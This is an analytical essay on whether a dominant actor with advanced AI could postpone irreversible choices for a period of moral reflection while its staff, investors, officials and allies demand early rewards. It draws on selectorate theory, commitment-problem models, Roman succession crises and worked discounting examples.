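# Supporters' demands for early rewards and a dominant AI actor's willingness to wait for moral reflection

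## The long reflection and the supporters a dominant actor depends on

The long reflection is a proposed period, after humanity has made itself safe from extinction and comparable disasters, in which it puts off large irreversible choices and works out what is of value. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. They argue for it mainly because earlier societies confidently held moral views that now look appalling. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, a serious and very able moral thinker who defended slavery. If people today are making errors that serious without noticing, they should be slow to make choices that nobody can undo.

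The proposal has become more pressing with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which might give one person, company, state or alliance enough power to make such choices for everybody. Such an actor might sincerely want to wait, but the people who helped it gain power by working for it, funding it, obeying it or allying with it will expect something in return, probably soon. Giving them what they want may close off some of the choices that the reflection was supposed to keep open.

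### Ord's sequence and how long it would take

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes a three-phase strategy for humanity, which the forum post *What is existential security* lays out largely in passages from the book. Humanity first reaches existential security, then carries out the long reflection, and only then acts on the largest scale to achieve its potential. Existential security is a condition in which the risk of extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia is low and stays low. Even a low risk adds up if it persists. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Ord puts safety first because humanity can take a long time to reflect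 only if it can expect to survive that long.

*Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on *The Precipice*, quotes passages in which Ord hopes the long reflection will find the true answer to the question of which future is best. If it cannot, he would accept the answer people would converge on if they reflected under ideal conditions, or, failing that, the best conciliation between the remaining views. He wants ordinary life to continue meanwhile, and he thinks people could act before the reflection was complete if they were confident enough about the broad direction. The review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that questions about evidence and probability cannot wait, because people have to settle them to get through the dangerous period. Different degrees of scepticism could turn Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe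 this century into one in a thousand.

Proposed lengths for the long reflection vary widely. The entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists centuries or more (Ord), perhaps tens of thousands of years (the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford), thousands or millions of years (the writer Wei Dai), and perhaps a million years (MacAskill, in 2018). MacAskill reasons that even a very long reflection would be short relative to the future. In another interview collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. That is one part in a hundred thousand of a billion-year future, and he compares it to a person spending a few minutes choosing a career.

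By 2026 some advocates had taken up a much faster version, the deep reflection. In *For A Deep Reflection*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog grants that nobody will freeze progress for a thousand years of reflection, but he argues that nobody needs to. Computing gets cheaper and AI systems get better, so at some point AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand. This argument rests on a guess about how well AI will do moral philosophy, a field with no agreed test of success. Speed also does not fix a problem that a reader raises in a reply under the essay, that any step in a chain of reasoning may be mistaken and that long reasoning without checks against experience therefore tends to go astray.

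Advocates also disagree about who would decide. MacAskill said in 2018 that it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He preferred that they supply arguments while people made the judgments, or at least handed that role over very gradually. By contrast, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that once AI systems are aligned, coherent and well tested, people should give them most high-stakes decisions, and should build them so that moral argument can change their priorities.

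For an actor with supporters to satisfy, the most important of these disagreements is probably over how long the reflection should last. No investor will wait ten thousand years for a return, and few officials will serve in exchange for a benefit to their remote descendants. A five-year wait is more plausible, since people already accept delays of about that length in pensions, share grants and treaties.

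### Which decisions are to wait

The settlement of space comes up most often. According to *How to make the future better*, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so how countries, companies or individuals first divide them could shape the future for a very long time. The essay therefore favours delaying large-scale extraction and settlement, and restricting what anyone may claim in the meantime. Treaties or decisions by the leading countries could set these rules, which might range from outright bans to requiring multilateral approval before a claim.

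Advocates would also put off adopting a constitution that later generations could not amend, and designing new minds in large numbers. Moral theories disagree about when creating new minds is good. Total utilitarians measure a population's value by the sum of its welfare, while critical-level theorists sum how far each life's welfare lies above or below some threshold. If the threshold is 1, creating a trillion digital minds with a welfare of 0.5 each adds half a trillion units of value on the total view and subtracts half a trillion on the critical-level view. An actor that fills a solar system with such minds is acting on one answer to an unsettled question, even if it doesn't know about the dispute.

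These decisions are special because of lock-in. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of society as locked in from a given moment if its long-run fate was notably uncertain until then and only a few outcomes have a real chance afterwards. MacAskill adopts this definition in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

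In an example from MacAskill, a single dominant power trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, to enforce one particular constitution. The power gives the AGI control of the military and police machines, stores copies of it in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have not drifted. The day before this happens, any number of constitutions might be in force a thousand years later, but the day after, one of them is overwhelmingly likely. Life under it could still change a good deal from decade to decade, because lock-in narrows the range of long-term outcomes without necessarily stopping change. MacAskill also concedes that lock-in is a matter of degree, with no sharp line between it and other lasting effects. The harm that an early reward might do is also a matter of degree.

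People disagree about which changes a long reflection should forbid. In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant suggests that a reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as it forbade those that are irreversible even in principle. Another replies that reversal is always a question of cost and coordination, and that almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible if one allows a high enough cost.

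MacAskill has since described the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, an intermediate state from which a society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even though nobody in it yet knows what that future would look like. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* introduces the concept and contrasts it with utopianism, which picks the destination in advance, and with a piecemeal approach that solves the most urgent problems one at a time. A viatopia would have material abundance, scientific knowledge, little risk of catastrophe and institutions in which better arguments tend to win, and it would keep a wide range of futures possible. A society could keep most of these features while paying many people large sums of money. Rewards conflict with keeping futures open only when someone wants a reward that would close some of them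 off.

### The actor and its supporters

Ord writes throughout about what "we" should do. *Reading List Preview* asks who "we" are, and notes that most people alive during the Renaissance, to which Ord compares the long reflection, had no part in it. With advanced AI, the group that decides might be very small. Here, a dominant actor is a person, company, state or alliance whose control of advanced AI lets it decide large questions over the objections of others. Deferral is such an actor's choice to leave the largest of those questions open until reflection has taken place.

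*The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that whoever reaches space first will very probably hold some serious moral error, and so should defer building a utopia rather than base it on that error. MacAskill thinks a world dictator would make deferral less likely, though not impossible. A dictator might later give up power or reflect at length, but he may also want to entrench his own rule, and he need never meet an opposing argument. Even a thoughtful and patient ruler would face demands from other people, which could also make deferral less likely.

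Supporters here are the people and bodies whose withdrawal could make the actor lose its position. Staff and investors are among the most important. Staff train the systems, run them and understand how they fail. They can resign, slow down, join a rival or publish what they know. In return for their work, they usually expect pay, shares they can sell, and some say over the purposes that drew them to it. Investors pay for chips and data centres long before revenue covers the cost. They can refuse the next round of funding, and they expect a return within a period their own clients will tolerate, often along with voting rights.

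Officials are the civil servants, soldiers, police and regulators who carry out decisions. They can disobey openly or by delaying, and they tend to want office, budgets, legal protection and particular policies. Allied states contribute territory, energy, components, bases and recognition, or refrain from joining the other side. In return, they expect security guarantees, access to the technology, a share of the proceeds and sometimes territory.

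A company depends on its staff and investors, while a government depends on officials and allies. A company can fail if a few hundred employees leave or one lender loses patience. If it took on the powers of a government, it would need all four groups, at least until its machines could do those groups' work.

### The argument in four steps

The worry about supporters is a chain of four claims:

1. A dominant actor needs supporters. It can override outsiders, but it cannot override the people through whom it does the overriding.
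2. The supporters want rewards soon. They have bills, rivals, elections and limited lifespans, and they know that the actor's need for them may not last.
3. They will not accept promises instead. Once the actor's position is secure, it has less reason to pay what it owes, and supporters who can foresee this will ask for payment while they can still enforce it.
4. The rewards settle matters that reflection was meant to decide. An ally that receives territory, or a faction of staff that receives a guarantee about how the next generation of AI will think, holds a piece of the future that the actor had intended to leave open.

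The conclusion requires all four to hold, and a person may doubt any of them separately. The first depends on how many supporters an actor needs, which is the subject of selectorate theory, the political science of what leaders must pay to stay in power. AI-enforced agreements might weaken the third by making a promise of later payment believable. The fourth is arguably the weakest, since a cash bonus, unlike a title to part of the distant galaxies, doesn't decide what happens to them. Supporters might also make deferral only expensive rather than impossible, in which case a rich enough actor could still pay for it.

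The case draws on two literatures that seldom meet. Moral philosophers give the reasons for waiting and describe what must wait, and political scientists explain how rulers keep their backers. Felix Stocker comes close to joining the two in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020). He argues that a long pause would force many individuals and groups to give up short-term gains, for instance from new technologies, for the sake of people further from them in time than the builders of the pyramids are. Anyone who expected a large prize for moving first, such as the first group to explore the galaxy, would then have reason to break the pause. Since everybody could work this out, nobody would count on the pause lasting, which would make breaking it more attractive still. Stocker considers a whole society under a pause, with defectors at its edges. The four-step argument places the pressure inside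 the actor's own coalition, where those who want to break the pause are the people who keep the actor in power.

Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson go further and think the long reflection is itself a mistake. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, observes that many small local choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that are too hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that merely stopped nuclear wars or pandemics. People would grow used to a static world, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Stocker objects that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global hegemon, which is the sort of arrangement the reflection was supposed to examine before anyone built it. He also doubts that there is one best answer to find. The deep reflection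 avoids some of these problems, since a pause of a few years needs much less policing than one of centuries, though Stocker replies that people could still set themselves on a bad path while building the machine that does the thinking. If the critics are right, supporters who press a dominant actor to give up on a long reflection do no harm by that, and may even prevent a stagnant world government. Their particular demands could still be harmful, because a bad allocation of the galaxies is bad whether or not a long debate would have produced a better one.

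## How much a leader must pay to keep its supporters

An actor that depends on supporters might still need to give them very little. A ruler who keeps nine-tenths of what he controls has plenty left for his own plans, including waiting, while one who must hand over everything each year can't postpone anything his backers want now. Whether supporters threaten a leader's ability to wait therefore depends first on how much he must give them, and selectorate theory is the best-known attempt to work out that amount.

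The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed selectorate theory to explain why some governments provide schools and courts while others enrich a clique. They assume that every leader wants above all to stay in office, and that the cost of doing so depends on two numbers. The selectorate (S) is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and so everyone who might one day become an essential supporter. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest group of them whose backing keeps the leader in power. In a democracy, S is the electorate and W is roughly half of it. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, a set of lecture slides on the theory, identifies the selectorate in a one-party state as the party's members and the winning coalition as its central committee, and in a junta as the officer corps and some critical group of generals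 and colonels, respectively.

### The contest between leader and challenger

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe politics as a contest that repeats every period. The leader has a budget, R, and needs at least W supporters to hold power. She offers public goods, which benefit everyone (national defence, the rule of law), and private goods, which only her coalition receives (cash, monopolies, permission to take bribes), and she keeps the rest of the budget. A challenger then names his own coalition and makes a rival offer. He takes over only if he draws away enough of her supporters to leave her with fewer than W and has at least W himself. Since he gets nothing if he loses, he offers the whole budget.

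The size of the coalition affects how the leader rewards it. In the paper's example, $1,000 can either buy a public good worth $20 to everybody or go to the coalition in cash. Ten supporters would prefer the cash, at $100 each, but a hundred would prefer the public good because their share of the cash would be only $10. Leaders with broad coalitions therefore provide more public goods, even if they are no kinder than dictators. A company that depended on a few hundred people could probably pay them in shares, whereas an alliance that needed the consent of millions would have to reward them largely with policy. Policy is more likely than cash to involve the questions that a long reflection is supposed to settle.

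Supporters stay loyal for less than the challenger offers because they are unsure what he will do after he wins. The sitting leader's preferences are known, and she has already filled her coalition with the people she likes or trusts most. The challenger's preferences become known only when he takes office, and he will then rebuild the coalition around his own favourites. A supporter who defects collects one large payment, but afterwards has only a W/S chance of a permanent place. The challenger cannot remove this risk by promising a place, because once in power he would have no reason to keep the promise (the commitment problem). The theory's name for the resulting attachment to the sitting leader is the loyalty norm. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Applications* describe W/S as the biggest single influence on a leader's survival.

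Leaders and supporters therefore want different institutions. A leader does best with a tiny coalition drawn from a huge selectorate, which rigged elections with universal suffrage provide. Coalition members want a small selectorate because it makes them harder to replace.

### A simplified price of loyalty

The simplified version below leaves out the published model's public goods, personal preferences and supporters who value each extra dollar less than the last. The leader pays supporters only in money, giving each x per period. Supporters value money in proportion to its amount, and they value a payment one period away at δ times the same payment today, where δ is between 0 and 1.

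A supporter who stays loyal receives x now, x again next period and so on forever, which is worth x/(1−δ) today. A supporter who defects receives R/W from the challenger at once. From the next period the challenger is an established leader who also pays x, but the defector has only a W/S chance of receiving it. Defection is therefore worth R/W + (W/S) × δx/(1−δ). The cheapest payment that keeps the supporter makes the two amounts equal:

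x = (R/W) × (1−δ) / (1−δW/S)

Suppose the budget is 100, the coalition has 10 members, the selectorate has 100 and δ is 0.9. The challenger offers each supporter 10. The leader needs to pay each only about 1.1 per period, which totals 11 and leaves 89. For a loyal supporter, those payments are worth about 11 today. A defector gets 10 at once plus a one-in-ten chance of later payments worth 9.9, which also comes to about 11. The survival condition that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive reduces to the same formula if we remove public goods and personal preferences and make the value of money linear.

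The table shows how the price changes, always with a budget of 100.

| Coalition W | Selectorate S | δ | Paid to each supporter | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 1.01 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.9 | 1.82 | 18.2 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.5 | 5.26 | 52.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.1 |

A small W/S reduces the leader's payments less than the theory's reputation might suggest. Making the selectorate ten times larger saves her less than one unit, while lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.5 costs her more than forty. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same direction of effect in the full model. Patient supporters give more weight to the leader's advantage in future payments, so they accept less today. Anything that makes supporters discount the future more, such as old age, a fund that must soon repay its clients or an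 expectation that the leader will stop needing them, raises the payment they demand.

The formula also treats supporters as interchangeable, but some are not. Engineers whom any rival would need just as badly run little risk by defecting. If an engineer has a 90% chance of a permanent place under the challenger, the payment needed to keep him rises from 1.1 to 5.3. If his place is certain, it rises to the full 10. A company with a small inner circle could therefore have to pay its members a lot to stay loyal if few outsiders could do their work.

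The amount a leader must pay changes under other assumptions. If the value of money to a supporter grows with its square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much, the leader in the main example can stay in power by paying 1.2 of 100. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* models a single contest with no later periods, in which a defector has only a W/S chance of receiving the challenger's first payment. With a budget of 1,000, a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 100, its leader spends about 123, or 12%, which is close to the simplified formula's 11%. With a coalition of 50, she spends about 53%, compared with 18% under the simplified formula. The required payment thus depends a good deal on whether a rival can pay defectors on the day they change sides.

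The leader might be able to use the 89 units she keeps to leave large questions open for longer. Selectorate theorists usually picture her spending this surplus on palaces or pet projects, or holding it in reserve to calm supporters in a crisis, but the mathematics also allows her to spend it on deferral.

### The first period after victory

The analysis so far has assumed that supporters know the leader will keep them. But a leader who has just won power has not yet shown whom she prefers, so her supporters may be as unsure of her as they are of the challenger. Their chance of a permanent place is then W/S under either, so they compare only what each would pay them today. In the example, the new leader must match the challenger's offer of 10 per supporter, which takes her entire budget of 100.

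The payment a new leader must make in the first period falls linearly as her supporters become more confident of a permanent place under her. She must pay about 60 if they think they have an even chance of one, and 11 if they are certain.

This timing is bad for deferral, because an actor that meant to leave the largest questions open would have to say so soon after victory, when its supporters could demand the most and it had the least to spare. An actor that had run out of money might also start paying supporters with promises of future offices, policies or territory.

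The model in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger, 2024) reaches the same extreme. It compares two leaders, each with a coalition of 300 and a selectorate of 10,000. One leader's supporters are sure of their places, and she keeps about 20,800 units out of revenue of roughly 104,000, or a fifth. The other's supporters are no surer of a place under her than under a rival, and she keeps nothing. (The printed results follow only if the discount factor is 0.5 and the tax rate 0.55. The text gives the reverse, probably because the two values were swapped by mistake.) Even the secure leader keeps far less than the roughly half of revenue that the simplified formula would allow her with the same discount factor. In Zeilberger's model, the leader also rewards supporters with public goods, which defectors still enjoy whoever is in charge, so she has less to threaten them with.

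Zeilberger does not think that either extreme describes a real government. Supporters learn something about any leader from her time in office, even if she purges people often, and no supporter of an autocrat can be certain of staying in favour. Since insecurity raises what a leader must pay, members of an inner circle can have a reason to tolerate purges, or even to unsettle their own ranks. A leader who wants a surplus would do better to make her inner circle feel safe early on, though a guaranteed permanent place is itself a reward that she may later find hard to withdraw.

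Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had already suggested that a leader's learning takes years in practice and that an autocrat's coalition is unstable until that learning is complete. Autocrats last about twice as long in office as democratic leaders on average, and those who get through the first few years tend to last a long time.

*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) turns this suggestion into a model. A new leader starts with some supporters she will turn out to like and some she will not, without knowing which are which. In each period she has some chance of recognising any given supporter she will not like, and she purges those she recognises. If, for illustration, she will like half of her supporters and recognises each of the rest with probability 0.3 per period, a supporter's risk of being purged is 15% in the first period, about 4% five periods later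 and under 1% after ten. As the risk falls, a place in the coalition becomes more valuable, the members become more loyal and the leader cuts her spending.

In this model the leader never spends enough to guarantee that she stays in power. Supporters also respond to events she does not control, such as a bad harvest or a scandal, so she stops spending when a further reward would improve her chance of survival too little to be worth it. A new leader can therefore pay less than the full price of her supporters' loyalty and accept some risk of losing power. A dominant AI actor could do the same to allow time for moral reflection, if it were willing to risk its position.

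### Galba, Pertinax and the guards' bonuses

Two Roman emperors fell within months of taking power, after disputes over what they owed soldiers. Emperors depended for their lives on the Praetorian Guard, their troops at Rome, who had come to expect a bonus from each new ruler.

In AD 68 Nymphidius Sabinus, a commander of the Praetorian Guard, persuaded the guardsmen to abandon Nero by promising them a bonus in the name of Galba, then governor of a province in Spain. Plutarch's *Life of Galba* puts the offer at 7,500 drachmas for each guardsman and 1,250 for each soldier serving elsewhere (30,000 and 5,000 sesterces). The guardsmen's share was double what Claudius had paid in 41 and came to about ten years' wages. Plutarch thought nobody could raise such a sum without doing the world more harm than Nero had done. Galba refused to pay, saying he was used to choosing his soldiers, not buying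 them. Guardsmen killed him in the Forum on 15 January 69, about seven months after Nero's death.

The unpaid bonus was one of several causes of Galba's fall. The legions on the Rhine refused to renew their allegiance on 1 January and proclaimed their own commander, Vitellius. Galba then adopted a young aristocrat, Piso, as his heir, which drove his disappointed and heavily indebted ally Otho to organise the coup. Galba had also executed prominent men without trial. Tacitus, writing in the *Histories* some forty years later, still believed that even a small gift from the old man would have won the soldiers over. Otho had been cultivating them with modest sums, including 100 sesterces to each man of the cohort on duty whenever Galba dined at his house. If Tacitus was right, a new ruler can keep his supporters for much less than others have promised them on his behalf, and Galba's mistake was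 to pay nothing.

Pertinax took power on 1 January 193, after conspirators including Laetus, the guard's commander, had Commodus murdered. He promised each guardsman 12,000 sesterces. Cassius Dio, a senator then in Rome, writes that Pertinax found one million sesterces in the treasury, enough to pay 83 men, but sold off Commodus's possessions and paid the guards everything he had promised. According to the *Historia Augusta*, a later and much less reliable collection of imperial biographies, he paid only half. Dio adds that Pertinax annoyed the soldiers by claiming to have given as much as Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus, who had given 20,000.

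Guardsmen killed Pertinax on 28 March, after he had ruled for 87 days. Money was again only part of the trouble. Pertinax had stopped the soldiers from plundering civilians as they had under Commodus, and a group of them had already tried to replace him with the consul Falco. Laetus had also turned against him and was executing soldiers, supposedly on Pertinax's orders. If Dio's account is correct, Pertinax gave the soldiers one of the theory's private goods, the money he had promised, but took away another, the chance to plunder.

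The guards then invited bids for the throne. Dio reports that Didius Julianus won by raising his offer from 20,000 to 25,000 sesterces a man. About nine weeks later the general Septimius Severus approached Rome with his army, and the guards abandoned Julianus. Severus permanently dismissed them all and replaced them with men from his own legions. A small W/S is supposed to make supporters fear losing their places, but that risk did not stop the guards from selling their support to the highest bidder.

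### When the budget grows

Advanced AI might make a dominant actor enormously rich, but in the simplified formula the actor would still have to pay its supporters the same share of its budget. The payment rises in exact proportion to the budget, because a larger budget lets the challenger offer more. If the budget grows from 100 to 1,000, the supporters' total rises from 11 to 110 and the leader's surplus from 89 to 890.

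*The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999) describes an economy with weak legal and political institutions, where several powerful groups can each draw on the country's capital through the public budget. When the country receives a windfall, such as from a rise in the price of its exports, the groups increase what they take by more than the windfall itself, so less shared capital is left and growth falls.

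A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two groups share a pot that earns 8% a year, and each can move money out of it into private holdings that earn 4%. Withdrawals settle where the pot's return, minus what the other group takes, equals the 4% each group could earn privately. Each group then takes 4% of the pot a year, so together they take 8% and the pot stays the same size. If a windfall raises the pot's return to 10%, each group takes 6%. Total withdrawals rise by four points to 12%, and the pot shrinks by 2% a year.

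The result requires at least two groups strong enough to take from the pot, and nobody able to refuse them. The effect weakens where power is more widely spread, as Lane and Tornell also find. With five groups in the same calculation, the windfall raises withdrawals from 5% to 7.5%, and the pot still grows at 2.5%. The groups also need somewhere private to put what they take. If they can only spend it, the effect appears only when they are very willing to shift spending between years when returns change. Economists measure this willingness by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which would have to exceed 2 for two groups. Most estimates for households are below 1.

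A leader who controls the budget, as selectorate theory assumes, does not face the voracity effect. A company with audited accounts and a register of shareholders is also fairly safe, since its investors cannot take the cash themselves. An alliance of several states that jointly won control of advanced AI, but never agreed who could draw on the proceeds, would be much closer to Lane and Tornell's case. Some oil-producing countries put their revenue into funds with strict withdrawal rules partly to avoid this problem.

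### Tests against data on governments

The most serious criticism of selectorate theory is statistical. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003), the book that made the theory famous, compared many countries and reported that coalition size predicted economic growth, civil liberties, public health and much else, even after controlling for how democratic each country was. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) found that the book's analysis had not properly controlled for democracy.

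Coalition size and democracy are closely correlated (about 0.8), so a fair comparison has to leave out the variation they share. The book replaced each country's democracy score with the part of it that coalition size could not predict. This credits all the shared variation to coalition size, and Clarke and Stone prove that it gives exactly the same estimate for coalition size as leaving democracy out. When they put the real scores back, 33 of 70 results either lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction. In the book's estimates, government spending as a share of national income was 2.3 percentage points higher with the largest coalition than with the smallest. In the corrected estimates, it was 4.5 points lower. The book's estimate of the gain in life expectancy was more than four times the corrected one.

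An earlier, longer draft by Clarke and Stone (2006) examines private benefits, which matter more for how much a leader must pay supporters. The estimated effect of coalition size on corruption fell from 4.87 to 0.68, and the results for black markets and construction contracts were no longer significant. A second test uses the share of voters whose parties joined the government, a more direct measure of W/S. Only 2 of 32 results supported the theory, and 10 contradicted it. However, that measure covers only twenty democracies, so it provides little evidence about regimes with small coalitions.

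Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests that did not use it. They controlled instead for the elements of democracy that their measure of coalition size did not already contain. Coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. The remaining dispute is partly about how to describe the overlap between coalition size and democracy, since competitive elections are a feature of democracy and also a reason leaders need many supporters. The new results make it reasonable to believe that governments with broad coalitions provide more public goods.

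None of this tests the price formula. Clarke and Stone point out that the book's measures of W and W/S are correlated at 0.99, so the data cannot separate the effect of a large coalition from the effect of a weak loyalty norm. That matters because a strong loyalty norm is what lets a leader pay supporters less. The measure of W has only five possible values, based on questions such as whether the regime is military and whether more than one candidate competes for power, and it does not count supporters. In a dictatorship or a private company, there may be no rule defining who the essential supporters are.

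The best evidence about new leaders comes from Melnick and colleagues, who used about 7,000 yearly observations of 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. They added up scores for public services, public-sector corruption (their stand-in for private rewards) and freedom of assembly. As their model predicts, the total falls as leaders stay longer, and the private share of rewards rises. Between a leader's first and tenth year, the total falls by only about 13% of a standard deviation, while moving from a fairly small coalition to a fairly large one changes it by about a whole standard deviation. When they compared each leader only with his or her own earlier years, the decline in freedom of assembly and the increase in torture remained statistically significant, but the other policy results did not.

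That drop is far smaller than the simplified model's fall from 100 to 11. However, the scores are experts' ratings of whole countries and would miss most of the dealings between a ruler and a few dozen people. Most of the leaders in the data also took over a working state, and many of their supporters could expect to keep their places. In that case, the simplified model predicts low payments from the start.

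## Why supporters want payment now, and what changes if AI can replace them

Even an actor that could easily reward its supporters now would often rather do so later. Waiting lets it avoid giving away territory, offices and policies until people have worked out which are safe to give. Supporters have reason to object because most people prefer rewards sooner. They also have a strategic reason, the commitment problem. Even if the actor is sincere, they can't verify its intentions, which may change once it no longer needs their help.

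### Debts to people who are losing their leverage

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson treats the commitment problem as central to politics. He models leaders who compete to establish regimes and need supporters to win. After winning, a leader is tempted to deny the costly debt he owes those supporters. Myerson finds that an absolute leader, who answers to no third party, can credibly recruit only limited support. He does better if he organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down.

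A small example, much simpler than Myerson's model, shows why. Suppose a leader values staying in power at 100 and has promised ten supporters 5 each. Together they raise her chance of surviving the next challenge by 60 percentage points, but any one of them adds only 2 points to what the other nine provide. If she quietly cheats one supporter, she saves 5 and loses 2, so she will cheat. Now suppose the ten meet regularly, hear each other's complaints and all leave if she cheats anybody. She would then lose 60 whether she cheated one supporter and saved 5 or cheated all ten and saved 50. She pays everybody, and because they know she will, they are willing to join her.

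The English Crown gained from a similar restraint. According to the Niskanen Center's *The paradox of power*, once lenders were certain that the Crown would repay its debts, it could borrow far more at a much lower cost, and it became better at winning wars with France than when it was less constrained. The Niskanen Center attributes these gains partly to a wider commitment to property rights, which helped the economy grow.

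A court protects supporters only while they can still hurt the leader, so supporters whose power comes and goes need some other protection. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this to explain why elites gave poor people the vote. During the nineteenth century most Western societies extended voting rights, and unprecedented redistribution followed. Their *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) argues that elites could not have satisfied the poor with money alone, because a transfer today did not ensure another one tomorrow. Their *A Theory of Political Transitions* adds that the poor could threaten revolution mainly in times of crisis, so the elite had little reason to keep paying once a crisis had passed.

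Suppose a revolution would be worth 100 to the poor, the elite can hand over at most 20 a year, and a crisis comes one year in five. A payment one year away is worth 0.9 of the same payment today. If the poor could rely on 20 every year, they would value it at 200 and would not revolt. But the elite will pay only in crisis years, so the poor can expect 20 in the current crisis and an average of 4 in each later year. That is worth only 56, so they revolt. If they instead had the vote and used it to give themselves 15 a year, they would get 150 and have no reason to revolt. The vote is worth more to them than a larger promised payment because they can use it in years without a crisis.

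If crises came in three years out of five, the crisis payments alone would be worth 128, and the elite could buy peace with money. So people may settle for money if their threat is permanent, but they need a share of power if it is about to fade. Acemoglu and Robinson published a correction to the paper in 2018, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. Both concern the paper's first proposition, which sets out when elites extend the vote, so the exact conditions are less certain than the reasoning about promises.

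In *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy*, the commitment problem arises only if the elite cannot hand over enough in a single period. An actor with enough ready money could pay its supporters everything it owed them at once and would not need to promise anything. But it would then face the reverse commitment problem, because supporters who had already been paid might leave. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize, gives the commitment problem as a reason why inefficient institutions often persist once rulers have set them up.

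Voting rights are harder to withdraw than payments, but governments have withdrawn them. After the last federal troops stopped supporting Reconstruction governments in 1877, the Southern states of the US gradually took the vote from most Black men through poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. Their right to vote had depended partly on outside force. Supporters of a dominant actor would have to ask what would defend their own guarantees if they lost similar protection.

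How quickly people lose their leverage also matters. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a rapid shift in power can cause a war even when both sides would do better with a deal. Suppose two sides share something that yields 10 a year and is worth 100 in total, and that fighting over it would destroy a tenth of it. One side has a 70% chance of winning today, so it can expect 63 from fighting. If its chance will drop to 30% next year, it will then have to accept 27, worth about 24 today. Even if its rival handed over all of this year's income, it would get only about 34 by waiting, so it fights. If its chance dropped only to 68%, waiting on the same terms would be worth about 65, and the two sides could make a deal. Supporters who expect to lose their usefulness over thirty years can bargain from year to year, but those who expect to lose it by next summer have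 reason to break with the actor now, or to demand something it cannot take back.

### The price of a delay

The cost of asking supporters to wait depends on how long they must wait and how far they trust the actor. Suppose a supporter can have a reward worth x to him now, or one worth V to him in T years. He thinks the chance of actually receiving the later reward is p, and he values anything a year away at δ times its value today. He should accept the delay if

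p × δ^T × V ≥ x

With δ at 0.95, a discount of about 5% a year, a reward 50 years away loses 92% of its value from the delay alone. If the supporter also thinks he has a 50% chance of receiving it, V must be about 26 times x. If he thinks the chance is 1%, V must be about 1,300 times x. The table gives the multiple he would need in other cases.

| Delay | 90% chance of payment | 50% chance | 1% chance |
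|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.4 | 2.6 | 129 |
| 10 years | 1.9 | 3.3 | 167 |
| 50 years | 14 | 26 | 1,300 |
| 100 years | 188 | 338 | 16,900 |

An actor with a reputation for paying can persuade supporters to wait through a five-year reflection by promising them slightly more than it would pay now, but an actor without one must promise far more. Even a supporter who trusts the actor completely would require a larger multiple to wait a century than one who hardly trusts it would require to wait five years. Over the thousands of years that some advocates of a long reflection have suggested, the multiples become absurdly large at any level of trust. Age also matters, since a fifty-year-old who must wait fifty years will probably die before the payment arrives, which lowers p unless he cares about his heirs or expects medicine to keep him alive.

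Economic growth might cover these multiples. Over 50 years, an actor's wealth would grow 26-fold at 6.7% a year and 1,300-fold at 15.4% a year. Both rates are far above the world economy's usual 3% or so, but growth might be much faster after highly capable AI arrives. If wealth doubled every year, it would grow 26-fold in under five years and 1,300-fold in just over ten. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, expect the people who make the main decisions in such a world to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today.

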